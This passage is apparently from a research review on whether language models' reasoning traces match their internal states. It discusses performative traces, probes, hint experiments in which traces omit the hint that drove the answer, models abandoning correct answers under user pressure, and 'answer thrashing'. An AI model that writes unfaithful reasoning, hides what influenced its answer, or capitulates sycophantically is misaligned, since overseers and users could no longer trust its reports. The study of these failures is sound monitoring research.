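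Even if R1 believed from the start that B was correct, the trace need not conflict with that belief. Chalmers's distinction between dispositional beliefs and judgments helps explain why. Someone who has known for years that Canberra is the capital of Australia might see it on a list with Sydney and Melbourne, think briefly about all three, and only then judge that the answer is Canberra. A friend could have predicted her answer all along, but she was really deliberating, and she never claimed that the answer was Sydney. Similarly, most of R1's traces on easy questions seem to delay the judgment rather than conflict with the belief.

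The case for conflict is stronger when the model writes about its own progress. Writing that it needs to recall a term suggests that it doesn't have the answer yet, which would be misleading if forced answering produced B immediately. "Wait, maybe it's A" expresses a doubt that the probe's output doesn't reflect. Second thoughts of this general kind appeared about once every fifty steps in R1's high-confidence traces, and those steps are the most likely to misrepresent the model's state. Even there, the model might be checking its answer, as people sometimes raise an objection to something they are already sure of.

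Boppana and colleagues suggest a third description, that the models are uncooperative speakers. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers are truthful and relevant, give as much information as the listener needs and no more, and express it clearly. Training rewards reasoning models mainly for correct final answers. This tends to keep their traces relevant and mostly accurate, because errors and digressions can lead to wrong answers, but it doesn't favor keeping traces short or announcing the answer early. The researchers concede that this account explains less about traces that rationalize an answer while omitting what drove it, such as a hidden hint. They also stress that they don't use "performative" to mean deceptive.

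Grice's account explains why a monitor can't rely on an answer appearing promptly in a trace. But calling the model uncooperative assumes that the trace is written for a reader. A student who works through a problem on scratch paper without first writing down the answer she expects isn't being uncooperative, because she is writing only for herself.

### Predicting the next candidate

A trace that weighs several candidates has to name them, and just before each name the activations must contain the information needed to write it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a probe could use this information and appear to have found a decision. They tested this on synthetic puzzles, using activations from just before a model named a wrong candidate. They trained one probe to predict the candidate about to be named and another to predict the final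 answer. With Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, the probe for the next candidate was right 97% of the time, while the probe for the final answer was right only 22% of the time, barely above the 19% expected from guessing. The final answer became easy to predict only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the model's conclusion and 86% one token before.

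This probably doesn't undermine the findings on MMLU-Redux. A probe found no sign of the puzzle answers before the model started writing, which suggests that the model has to work them out, as it does with hard questions, rather than recall them. When Han and colleagues tested a different model, Qwen3-8B, on MMLU questions with a probe that could use the whole trace so far, the final answer was much easier to predict than the next candidate. They can't say why the result reversed, because the model, task, positions and probe all changed together. But their puzzle results show why a high probe output at one point in a trace doesn't establish that the model has decided, unless researchers check what else the probe might be predicting.

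Low probe accuracy can also mislead. In *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, a post about Google's Gemma-3-27B, single-token probes stayed near chance on two-option questions until about the last 40 tokens of traces that averaged 260. The post concludes that the model uses the trace as a scratchpad and computes its answer very late. That may be right, but single-token probes also failed on R1, where attention probes and forced answering succeeded. The post's probes also targeted the correct answer, which wasn't always the one Gemma gave. The post proposes forced answering on the same traces as a next step, which would help show whether the answer was absent or the probes missed it.

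### Nine models, step by step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared when answers appear in activations and when they appear in text, across nine models and seven question sets. After each reasoning step, they used the logit lens to estimate the probability of the correct answer's token, and they counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. They counted the trace as having arrived once the correct answer appeared anywhere in it. On average, the two classifications agreed at 61.9% of steps.

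Agreement depended heavily on the questions. It was 91% for one model on a set of logic problems and 4% for another on a set of planning problems. On GPQA-Diamond, agreement was between 70% and 81% for every model, which fits the finding that traces on those questions follow the model's progress fairly well. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, agreement was about 90% for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models but 19% for the 14-billion-parameter model. It's hard to see why the middle-sized model would reason so differently, so some of the variation may come from how agreement was measured.

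The measure tracks the correct answer, not the answer the model favors. It therefore counts a model that is confidently heading for a wrong answer as uncommitted, and if a trace mentions the correct answer only to reject it, the trace still counts as having reached that answer. The logit lens also shows what the model might write next, so Han and colleagues' concern about candidates that are about to appear applies here too.

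Li and colleagues then sorted 168,302 mismatch events with five overlapping detectors. They classed 58.0% as "confabulated" steps, in which the text continued but the signal hardly changed. They use the word to describe a pattern over time and leave open whether the steps do some work that the signal misses. The detector for early commitment did not fire for 85% of these events, so the 58.0% figure is not the share of mismatches in which a model had clearly decided early. That detector requires the signal to settle on the answer at least two steps before the text states it. Another 15.5% of the events were labeled "contradictory states", which means a strong disagreement between the signal and the arrival of the answer, not that the trace argued for something else.

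Their interventions are more persuasive than the labels. Cutting a trace at a confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step. Replacing the text of confabulated steps left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighboring or random steps lowered it more. Much of the confabulated text therefore seems to have contributed little to the answer. In a separate test, removing the direction associated with the answer from the activations changed whether the model was right on 55% of questions in the most affected case. That figure comes from only 20 questions and the strongest of several settings, but it suggests that this direction affects the output.

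Two studies seem to conflict on when models reason performatively, but their results don't yet amount to a real disagreement. Li and colleagues found that agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy most, with a correlation of −0.42, whereas Boppana and colleagues found the largest gaps on questions that needed little reasoning. The correlation depends largely on the planning problems and isn't statistically significant when calculated from ranks. The studies also measure different things, since one tracks the correct answer and the other predicts the model's own answer.

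### Newer models

R1 and GPT-OSS date from 2025, and the evidence about newer models is piecemeal. Of the nine models in the step-level study, Qwen3.5-9B had the highest share of confabulated steps, at 75%. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports contrary evidence from measuring how probable a model's final answer was given only part of its trace. If the whole trace were performative, the answer would be about as probable early as at the end. In nearly all the models, the average probability rose towards the end, which suggests that they were using their traces. But an average can rise even if many individual traces are performative, so this result is compatible with a mixture of the kind found in R1.

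*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including two from Google's newer Gemma 4 family, and confirmed that probes combining many tokens outperform single-token probes. The main task was to predict whether a model's final response would be harmful. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, single-token probes averaged 72, while probes that kept the strongest signals from the whole trace averaged 92.5. The weakness of single-token probes is therefore not limited to R1, although predicting harm is a different task from predicting which option a model will choose.

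OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model's traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding is based largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring.

### Answers without the count

In performative reasoning, the trace contains more work than the answer seems to need. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, found many traces that contain too little work. They asked 205 models to count the identical items in a string, such as a long row of the letter "a" separated by commas. Models typically gave exact counts up to a certain length and then failed abruptly, with a median limit of 50 items. Turning reasoning on multiplied the number of tokens by more than two hundred but didn't change the typical limit.

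Dai and Fan examined 697 traces that ended in a wrong number. In 434 of them, a reader couldn't derive the number from the visible reasoning. Some traces named a total before any counting and then presented checks that agreed with it, while others described a method without carrying it out. Of 80 answers that were correct beyond the model's usual limit, 30 also came with no count. One model stopped its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. Another wrote that it had performed multiple checks, but it showed no work and gave the wrong total for a string of only 37 items.

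The trace and the answer agree in these cases, since the model that wrote 198 in its trace also answered 198, but the trace doesn't show how the model got that number. A few exact answers could be lucky guesses. Some companies release only a summary of the trace, so the model may sometimes have done the count in text the researchers never saw. Where the trace is complete, the model most likely already had an estimate in its activations and wrote it down.

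Dai and Fan looked for such estimates in six models whose activations they could examine. When the models answered immediately, a linear probe could recover the count from the last token of the prompt at every depth tested. Beyond a model's limit, the probe's estimate from an early layer still rose with the true count, even though the model's answers were wrong. Altering the count that the probe had found at the last token almost never changed the answer. Altering it at every item in the string, in the middle layers, changed the answer in three of the six models. The models apparently weren't using the count that the probe found at the last token. On a representational account, a count that plays no part in producing the answer would not be the model's belief about the number of items, however accurately a probe could recover it.

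## Traces that omit what drove the answer

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) asked the small reasoning model Qwen-3-8B a multiple-choice science question, and it answered A. When they asked again with a tag in the prompt that marked B as correct, it answered B. Its trace gave an argument for B but never mentioned the tag.

A performative trace does not yet state an answer that a probe can already predict. This trace openly supported B, the answer Qwen went on to give, but omitted why Qwen chose it. The sources of evidence can therefore agree on what a model believes but conflict on the reason for that belief.

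### Planting a hint

The hint experiment compares a model's answers to the same question with and without a planted suggestion. If the model switches to the suggested option, the suggestion probably caused the change, and researchers can check whether the trace mentions it. Without the unhinted version, they couldn't tell whether the model would have given that answer anyway.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern when it pointed to a wrong answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their explanations, the models defended the wrong answers in detail but never mentioned the pattern.

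Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on reasoning models. Their hints included a suggested answer from an expert, an answer hidden in metadata, and information the model wasn't supposed to have. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%.

Other models mention the hints more often. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models and found that they mentioned the hints at rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) also found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than models without a reasoning phase.

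These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a language model that judged the traces counted only 53.9% of them as acknowledging it. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched the same data for words such as "professor" and "expert" and found them in about 97% of the traces. But a trace can mention a professor without identifying the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. Across all six kinds of hint, 55.4% of cases had a relevant word in the trace but not in the visible answer, and 11.8% had one in neither. A weakness of the keyword analysis is that it included every answer that matched a wrong hint, even if the model would have made the same mistake without it.

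Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful traces on standard questions without hints. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. An applicant's name can also influence a hiring decision without appearing among the reasons the model gives.

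### Finding the hint in the activations

Mirtaheri and Belkin tested whether activations reveal an influence that the trace omits. They gave Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B four sets of multiple-choice questions with hints. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag in the prompt, or an answer that appeared to come from the model. They sorted the responses into three categories, shown here for a hint that favors B.

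| Category | Example answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | A | B |
| Resistant | A | A |
| Aligned | B | B |

Few responses switched to an option that the hint didn't favor, so most of the motivated cases reflect the hint's content, not just the presence of extra text in the prompt.

The researchers then trained probes on activations from before the trace began and from its last token. For the expert and tag hints, they excluded traces that contained the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". The first task was to identify which option the hint had favored. At the end of the trace, probe accuracy was above 86% for Qwen and Gemma in every setting, compared with 20% or 25% by chance. Accuracy was lower for Llama but still well above chance.

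In motivated and aligned cases, the model is about to give the hinted option as its answer, so a probe that detected only the coming answer would also score well. Resistant cases are more informative because the final answer doesn't follow the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin report that recovery remained accurate in these cases, so a probe can recover the hinted option B from a model's activations when the model is about to answer A.

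The hint is still in the prompt, so such a model's activations can represent B whatever the model concludes. That representation therefore doesn't show that the model secretly believes B. In the resistant cases, the model answers as if B were false, so its representation of B doesn't function as a belief.

How well probes recovered the hint also varied during a trace. When Qwen answered MMLU questions with an expert's hint, a probe on one middle layer identified the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the trace, close to chance midway through, and 95% of the time at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. This return could mean that the hint is influencing the choice, or only that the model processes the whole prompt again when it has to pick a letter.

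A harder task was to tell motivated cases from aligned ones, where the final answer matches the hint in both. Probes at the end of the trace did this better than GPT-5-nano, a text monitor given the whole trace and the hint. Probes applied before the first word of the trace did about as well as the monitor. When the researchers used these early probes to separate motivated cases from all the others, including resistant ones, the probes scored between 65% and 82%. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random motivated case above a random case of another kind, so guessing would give 50%.

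The model's state before it starts reasoning therefore partly predicts whether it will switch to the hinted answer. But a model is presumably more likely to switch when it is unsure of the answer, so a probe might score above chance by detecting uncertainty about the question. Mirtaheri and Belkin do not establish which features their probes use or whether those features help cause the switch. A stronger monitor than GPT-5-nano might also have detected more from the text.

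### Stated reasons and actual choices

Models can also be wrong about their reasons when nobody has planted a hint. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked four models to choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. They ran the models with and without extended reasoning, and asked them to name their choice and the attribute that mattered most. This stated reason was part of the final answer, so the study compares two kinds of behavior and doesn't examine the trace.

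To find out what drove the choices, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to 4,800 choices for each model setting and subject area:

logit(*p*) = β₀ + Σ β*ᵢ* *dᵢ*

Here *p* is the probability of choosing option A, *dᵢ* is the number of levels by which A beats B on attribute *i*, and β*ᵢ* is the weight the model gives to that attribute. The attribute's contribution to the choice is β*ᵢdᵢ*. The driver is the attribute that contributes most to the predicted option.

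Suppose a model gives efficacy a weight of 1.2 and safety a weight of 0.9. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.2 and safety contributes 1.8. Safety is the driver, even though the model generally gives more weight to efficacy.

The regressions predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, so the models' choices were fairly systematic. But the attribute that a model named matched the driver only 61.0% of the time. Mismatches were more common when the top two attributes contributed similar amounts to the choice, occurring in 42.0% of cases in the quarter where the contributions were most similar, compared with 11.0% where they were furthest apart. The question is also slightly ambiguous, because a model that chose drug A and named efficacy might have been naming the attribute it weights most in general, not the one that drove that choice.

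A follow-up test suggests that many of the mismatches are real. Freedman and Toni removed either the stated reason or the driver from the problem in 314 cases where the two differed. Removing the driver changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for removing the stated reason.

Freedman and Toni describe the result as "superficial belief", borrowing from Schwitzgebel's dispositional account. The models behave as if they had priorities but can report them only in part. The evidence for these priorities comes from a narrow set of artificial choices, and Freedman and Toni don't claim it establishes belief in a fuller sense. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) gives a more favorable account of what models can report. In that study, researchers trained models to weigh attributes in particular ways and then asked them for the weight of every attribute, which avoids the ambiguity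 about which one mattered "most".

People misreport their reasons too. In an experiment described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to pick the best of four pairs of stockings, which were in fact identical. Shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nearly all of them denied that position had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior by inferring a plausible cause rather than observing the real one. Barez and colleagues describe something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which added 36 and 59 partly by using stored patterns for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had done this, it described the method of carrying digits taught in school. The shoppers and Haiku gave their explanations afterwards,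 whereas a reasoning trace comes before the final answer and may help to produce it. A trace that leaves out a cause therefore isn't necessarily a confabulation.

### When the cause casts doubt on the belief

A model may believe its answer even if its trace omits what caused it to give that answer. Similarly, a person can forget who told her that whales are mammals and still believe it. If Qwen had answered B both with and without the tag, we couldn't have inferred whether it believed B from the fact that its trace didn't mention the tag.

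But Qwen answered A without the tag. The weights were the same in both runs, so if lasting beliefs are in the weights, as Chalmers suggests, it is hard to say that Qwen had a lasting belief that B is correct. At most, it judged that B was correct while the tag was in the prompt. It may have sincerely made that judgment because it took the tag as evidence, or it may have just given the answer the user seemed to want.

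One way to test whether the arguments in a trace supported its answer is to remove the hint but keep the reasoning. If the model returns to the answer it gives without the hint, even with all its arguments for the hinted answer still in the prompt, those arguments weren't what supported the hinted answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches* with a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1. They chose 40 questions on which the hint, a professor's wrong suggestion, had influenced the model, and for each one they took a trace that gave the suggested answer without mentioning the professor. They then copied the first sentence of the trace, the first two sentences, and so on into a prompt without the suggestion, and had the model continue 100 times from each point.

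The more of the trace Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the suggested answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had apparently influenced many small steps, such as which facts the model recalled and whether it reconsidered. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning". The trace omits the hint, but the reasoning still helps to produce the answer, which makes it more plausible that the model was judging and not merely complying with the hint.

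*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) divides a hint's influence into two parts. The direct effect is how much the hint raises the probability of the suggested answer when the model keeps the trace it wrote without the hint. The indirect effect is how much that probability rises when researchers leave out the hint but give the model the trace it wrote with the hint. When the hint was a professor's suggestion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, even though the researchers had selected traces that didn't seem to mention the hint. Their automatic judge missed many mentions, so some of these traces probably did refer to it.

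Zaman and Srivastava conclude that a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Barez and colleagues also accept that a faithful trace can leave out much of the computation, but they require it to include every critical cause. A hint that changes the answer is surely critical, so by their definition Qwen's trace is unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava's results still show that the steps a trace does contain can influence the answer.

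For tags like the one in Qwen's prompt, by contrast, the direct effect was generally larger than the indirect one. For the larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect was negative on both sets of questions tested, so the traces it wrote with the tag made the tagged option less likely once the tag was removed. If a model chooses B only while the tag is present, and its reasoning doesn't otherwise lead it to B, the omission of the tag from its trace casts doubt on whether it believed B at all.

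## Traces that reach one answer before the model gives another

The reasoning model Qwen3-32B correctly answered a four-option question about where the body has tonsillar tissue. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model went through the options again in its trace and ended with "The answer is C", which was right. But its reply to the user gave D as the correct answer.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) report this exchange in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* as an example of a more general pattern. In the hint experiments, a trace could omit what drove the answer, but it still supported that answer. Here, the model reaches one conclusion in its trace and then gives a different answer.

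### Challenging a correct answer

Li and colleagues asked each question, then challenged the model's answer eight times without offering any evidence. They repeated the question with each challenge and kept the whole conversation in the prompt. Some challenges expressed doubt or disappointment, one was an insult, and others appealed to majority opinion or to the user's expertise. Two suggested a specific wrong answer.

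The questions came from three sets: 700 four-option general-knowledge questions from MT-Consistency, 700 questions from MMLU-Pro, most with ten options, and 700 grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Most of the results concern Qwen3-32B, which can run with its reasoning mode on or off. The other models were GPT-OSS-20B and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. The researchers turned off Gemma's reasoning mode and prompted it to reason in its visible reply instead. A text monitor read each trace without seeing the question and named the option the reasoning had reached, if any.

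In their main measurement, Li and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly at first and then got wrong, and checked whether the trace for the first wrong reply still reached the right answer. With reasoning on, Qwen's trace did so in 34 of 67 cases on MT-Consistency and 20 of 40 on MMLU-Pro. The share was 55% when they removed the options from the MT-Consistency questions and had Qwen answer in its own words, so the pattern doesn't depend on multiple-choice letters. The share was lower on GSM8K, at 8 of 25, because the last step of a calculation is usually the answer, which leaves less room for the trace and the reply to differ.

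With reasoning off, the share of first wrong replies that contained correct reasoning fell to 23 of 179 on MT-Consistency and 12 of 82 on MMLU-Pro. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what a model works out and what it answers. But the MT-Consistency counts suggest that the share was higher with reasoning on mainly because reasoning prevented many of the other errors. Turning reasoning on raised the number of first wrong replies with correct reasoning only from 23 to 34, while it cut the number of other first wrong replies from 156 to 33.

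Results from the other models are too sparse to be conclusive. GPT-OSS-20B's trace was still correct in 12 of 14 cases on MT-Consistency and 9 of 17 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 4 of 21 and 2 of 9 for Gemma. Li and colleagues suggest that the mismatch depends on having a separate reasoning section, but acknowledge that these samples are small.

The monitor's readings are fairly reliable. GPT-4o reread 100 of the traces that the monitor had classed as reaching the correct answer before the model gave a wrong one. It named the same option as the monitor in 86 cases, found no clear conclusion in 13, and disagreed in one. It found a conclusion in every comparison case where trace and answer were both right, so some of the traces that preceded wrong answers were less decisive. The monitor read at most 6,000 characters of each trace, so it may have missed some changes of direction in longer ones.

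### The probabilities just before the answer

To find out where the wrong letters came from, Li and colleagues gave Qwen its completed trace and the opening words of an answer, then measured the probability it assigned to each option letter. When the trace was correct but the answer was wrong, the correct letter was the most probable 83.8% of the time, and its average probability was 0.82. The paper introduces this test as covering 12,600 replies, but the detailed results show that the 83.8% represents 67 of only 80 replies, all by Qwen3-32B.

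This is a form of forced answering, and the result is less surprising than it sounds, because the trace had just stated the correct answer. The probabilities also followed the trace when the trace was wrong and the final answer was right. In 197 such replies, the correct letter was the most probable one only 1.5% of the time. The test shows which answer Qwen would give if it had to answer immediately after the trace, but not why its final answer was different.

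Some of the mismatches may be due to chance. The software doesn't always pick the most probable token, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors that token. If the correct letter has a probability of 0.82 and the software samples letters in proportion to their probabilities, it will pick a wrong letter about one time in five. Even where Qwen's trace and answer were both right, the correct letter had an average probability of 0.96, which would mean one wrong pick in 25. Researchers who select replies with a correct trace and a wrong answer would collect these wrong picks. Li and colleagues don't give the temperature for their conversations, so it is unclear how many of the 80 cases are due to chance.

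They report that the errors were concentrated in replies to the two challenges that named a wrong answer, which chance alone would not explain. Their explanation is that Qwen's attention to the answer letter the user suggested overrides the trace's conclusion as the model writes its reply. This is plausible, but they didn't measure attention, and the explanation doesn't cover the tonsil question, where the user hadn't suggested D.

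### Making the answer follow the trace

Li and colleagues tried to correct answers that were wrong despite a correct trace by having the model write its response again whenever the monitor's letter differed from the answer. Overall accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points on MT-Consistency, where the new response did harm in 56% of these cases and corrected an error in 13%. It fell by 1.7 points on MMLU-Pro, where the figures were 35% and 19%.

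Li and colleagues explain that a trace written under pressure mentions both the user's wrong option and the correct one, so a model that rewrites its response to match the trace can pick up either. The procedure, as they describe it, also applied to every mismatch, including those where the trace was wrong and the answer right. In those cases, matching the trace would replace a correct answer with an error. The test of letter probabilities included 197 such replies and only 80 where the trace was right and the answer wrong. If those numbers roughly reflect the true proportions, the procedure would have introduced more errors than it corrected even if every rewrite had matched its trace.

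If the trace always shows what Qwen believed, then in those 197 replies Qwen believed a wrong answer but gave the right one. That might be true of some of them, but the failed remedy gives no reason to assume that the trace records the model's better judgment whenever trace and answer conflict.

### The same mismatch without an argument

This kind of mismatch can occur even when nobody challenges the model. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave models logic problems that required applying one rule repeatedly. One such rule was an invented operator called ZENT, which gives "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true. On problems of length seven, Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors in 450 attempts. In all 31, Claude got every step right and then stated the wrong final value.

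The mismatch occurred in 57 of 900 runs at a temperature of zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, and in 51 of 900 at a temperature of one, so random token choice doesn't explain these errors. In a separate set of 34 errors, Claude always worked out "true" and then declared "false". Rao and colleagues suggest that it falls back on "false" as uncertainty builds up over a long problem.

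When they put each of the 31 solutions into a new conversation and asked what value the last step had reached, Claude gave the correct value every time. They conclude that the error occurs when Claude produces the answer, not in its reasoning. Rereading is weak evidence about what Claude believed when it made the error, since GPT-4o also read the value correctly from 30 of the 31 solutions. But it shows that the text was clear, and nothing in the problem gave Claude a reason to think the answer was "false". Their conclusion doesn't easily explain why Claude made no errors in 300 problems when the prompt required it to look up the rule and state the result at every step, since its steps had already been correct. Perhaps the more explicit working made the last value harder to override.

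### Answer thrashing

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety and capabilities report that Anthropic published with the model in 2026, describes a case from training in which the model was calculating the area of a triangle. It repeatedly worked out that the area was 24 cm², but kept writing 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident," and later suggested that a demon had possessed it. At the end it derived 24 once more, then gave 48 as its final answer. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing" and had also seen it in the previous model, Opus 4.5.

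Training rewarded Opus 4.6 for matching a stored answer to each problem, and the stored answer to this problem, 48, was wrong. Each time the model answered 48, training made that answer more likely. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with wrong stored answers, and explains it as a conflict between the model's correct reasoning and an answer it had memorized. Anthropic saw no distressed behavior of this kind in ordinary use during a pilot.

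Measurements of the activations in the triangle case support this explanation, because they show a pull towards 48 before the model had calculated anything. Anthropic's researchers used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. A feature is a recurring pattern in the activations that researchers can link to a concept or an effect. The graph traced the answer 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was processing the problem statement. The researchers also used an activation oracle, which translates activations into words. For a token in the problem statement, one of its descriptions included "the standard answer is 48".

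Another feature, which represents panic and anxiety, was active during thrashing, but also in many long traces that expressed no distress. A feature for self-deprecating remarks about errors, usually in speech or typing, was active in many thrashing transcripts, and a feature for frustration was active in some. These features are evidence that the model represented what was happening as a mistake, but not that it felt anything.

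### Later Claude models

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic again reports thrashing, in roughly one in 10,000 training transcripts, about 70% less often than in Opus 4.6. Some cases involved variable names in code, where no wrong stored answer was responsible, so Anthropic now thinks that memorized sequences in general can cause thrashing. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right response.

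Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) doesn't list thrashing among the behaviors tracked during training. One behavior it does list, committing to an answer and then changing its mind at least ten times, might include some thrashing. The card's example, however, shows indecision instead. On a probability problem with two defensible readings, Opus 5 switched between 1/3 and 2/5 thirty times, gave reasons for each answer, and at one point put the odds at 50-50. In the triangle transcript, by contrast, Opus 4.6 kept rejecting one of the two numbers.

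### Habit, second thoughts or a second belief

The triangle case has some features of alief, Gendler's term for an automatic state that can conflict with belief. The problem statement triggers a tendency to answer 48, which persists after the model works out the right answer. But an alief includes a feeling along with the trigger and the response. In Mythos Preview, representations of negative emotions rose when the model first gave a wrong answer and fell when it recovered. If the same is true of Opus 4.6, its panic and frustration were reactions to the mistake rather than part of its cause. The case would then look more like simple habit, as when Ben drives towards a bridge he knows is closed.

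Opus 4.6 probably didn't change its mind at the last step, since it gave no argument for 48 and called it an accident. A change of mind is more plausible for Qwen, which might have reconsidered between finishing its trace and writing its reply. In 13 of the 80 replies, the correct letter wasn't the most probable even immediately after the trace. Those cases may include real changes of mind, although the monitor may also have misread some of the traces.

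The oracle's phrase "the standard answer is 48" doesn't show that Opus 4.6 had a second, conflicting belief, because an activation oracle produces sentences whether or not the model represented a claim. The variable names in Mythos Preview are a more informative case. A variable name isn't true or false, so a model can keep writing the wrong one without having a false belief. Since thrashing can occur without a second belief, its occurrence in the triangle case is no evidence of one.

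A follow-up question would provide better evidence. Suppose researchers told Opus 4.6, just after it answered 48, that the triangle's height was 6 cm and asked for the length of the base. An area of 24 gives 8 cm and an area of 48 gives 16 cm. If the model consistently answered 8, it would have written 48 without reasoning from it. If it sometimes answered 16, particularly when the question was worded differently from the training problem, that would support the idea of a second belief, or of a fragment in Egan's sense that guides some tasks and not others. Similarly, researchers could ask Qwen whether the underside of the tongue commonly has tonsillar tissue. Answer D implies that it does, and C implies that it doesn't. If Qwen's belief had changed to D, it should answer yes and continue to defend D in its next trace. If it had only produced the wrong letter, it should answer no.

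Steering would help distinguish a habit from a belief. If researchers suppressed the "say 48" feature and the thrashing stopped, that would confirm the feature was causing it. They would then need to check whether suppressing it also changed the answers to follow-up questions, as it should if the feature were part of a belief about the triangle. Anthropic doesn't describe such an experiment. For Qwen, the first step would be to repeat the conversations at a temperature of zero, because any mismatches that disappeared would need no psychological explanation.

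On present evidence, the triangle case is best described as an output failure caused by a trained habit. The habit explains why the wrong number was always 48. If the final answer determined what a model believes, we would have to say that Opus 4.6 believed the area was 48, despite its repeated calculations and statements to the contrary. Qwen's case is less clear, and its wrong answers may well come from a mixture of unlucky sampling, the user's suggestion and some changes in belief.

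### Weakness of will and slips of the tongue

For comparison, a person can act or speak contrary to a belief without having changed it. A smoker who concludes that she shouldn't have another cigarette but lights one anyway shows weakness of will. She does so on purpose, because she wants the cigarette, but she still thinks that she shouldn't smoke. A teacher who calls a boy by his older brother's name makes a slip of the tongue. She still knows who the boy is, didn't mean to say that name, and corrects herself when she hears it.

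Li and colleagues call Qwen's behavior "unfaithful capitulation", which suggests something like weakness of will. The comparison holds only if Qwen concludes that it should tell the user C and then says D for some contrary motive, such as ending the argument. In the tonsil example, the quoted parts of the trace discuss anatomy, not what to tell the user. Giving in also wouldn't be weakness of will if Qwen judged that agreeing was the best thing to do, just as a shop assistant who humors an angry customer may be insincere without being weak-willed.

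Researchers can test whether an error has a motive by changing the incentive. A smoker who has bet a month's salary on quitting will probably resist the next cigarette, but a teacher who has bet as much on getting names right might still call a student by the wrong one. Researchers could tell Qwen that an examiner, not the user, would see its final answer. If Qwen then gave the answer its trace had reached, the original errors would look like attempts to placate the user. If the errors continued at the same rate, they would look more like slips.

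In an interview before its release, Opus 4.6 described thrashing as "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it", which suggests weakness of will. But Anthropic had shown drafts of the system card to some of the instances it interviewed, and the comment seems to be an interpretation of the behavior rather than a memory of it. The transcript fits a slip better, because the model rejects 48 and tries to correct it. The correction fails many times, though, which is unusual for a slip. People usually stop making a slip soon after they notice it, although someone who writes last year's date in January may do it again on the next form.

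In some lines of the transcript, Opus 4.6 seems to give in, as when it proposes to accept 48 and move on. It may have been choosing an answer that it still thought was wrong, or just continuing the text as an exasperated person would. When Mythos Preview couldn't stop producing the wrong answer, it sometimes submitted an empty list, which would be odd if it believed that answer.

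## Statements that conflict with a model's internal representations

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) introduces a puzzle about the language models of the time with an example about Sting, the singer who became famous with a band called the Police. When asked whether Sting was a police officer, a model gave "yes" a high probability, but a truth probe on its activations rated "no" as more likely. Opus 4.6 wrote in its trace that 48 was an accident, but these models wrote no trace, so only their activations suggested that anything was wrong.

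Other researchers had found that truth probes were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and some compared this mismatch to deception. Liu and colleagues looked for other ways the mismatch could arise.

### Three explanations from 2023

Researchers tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three sets of two-answer questions. They compared the probabilities each model gave the two answers, then trained a linear probe on the model's activations to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, rather than to predict the model's own answer.

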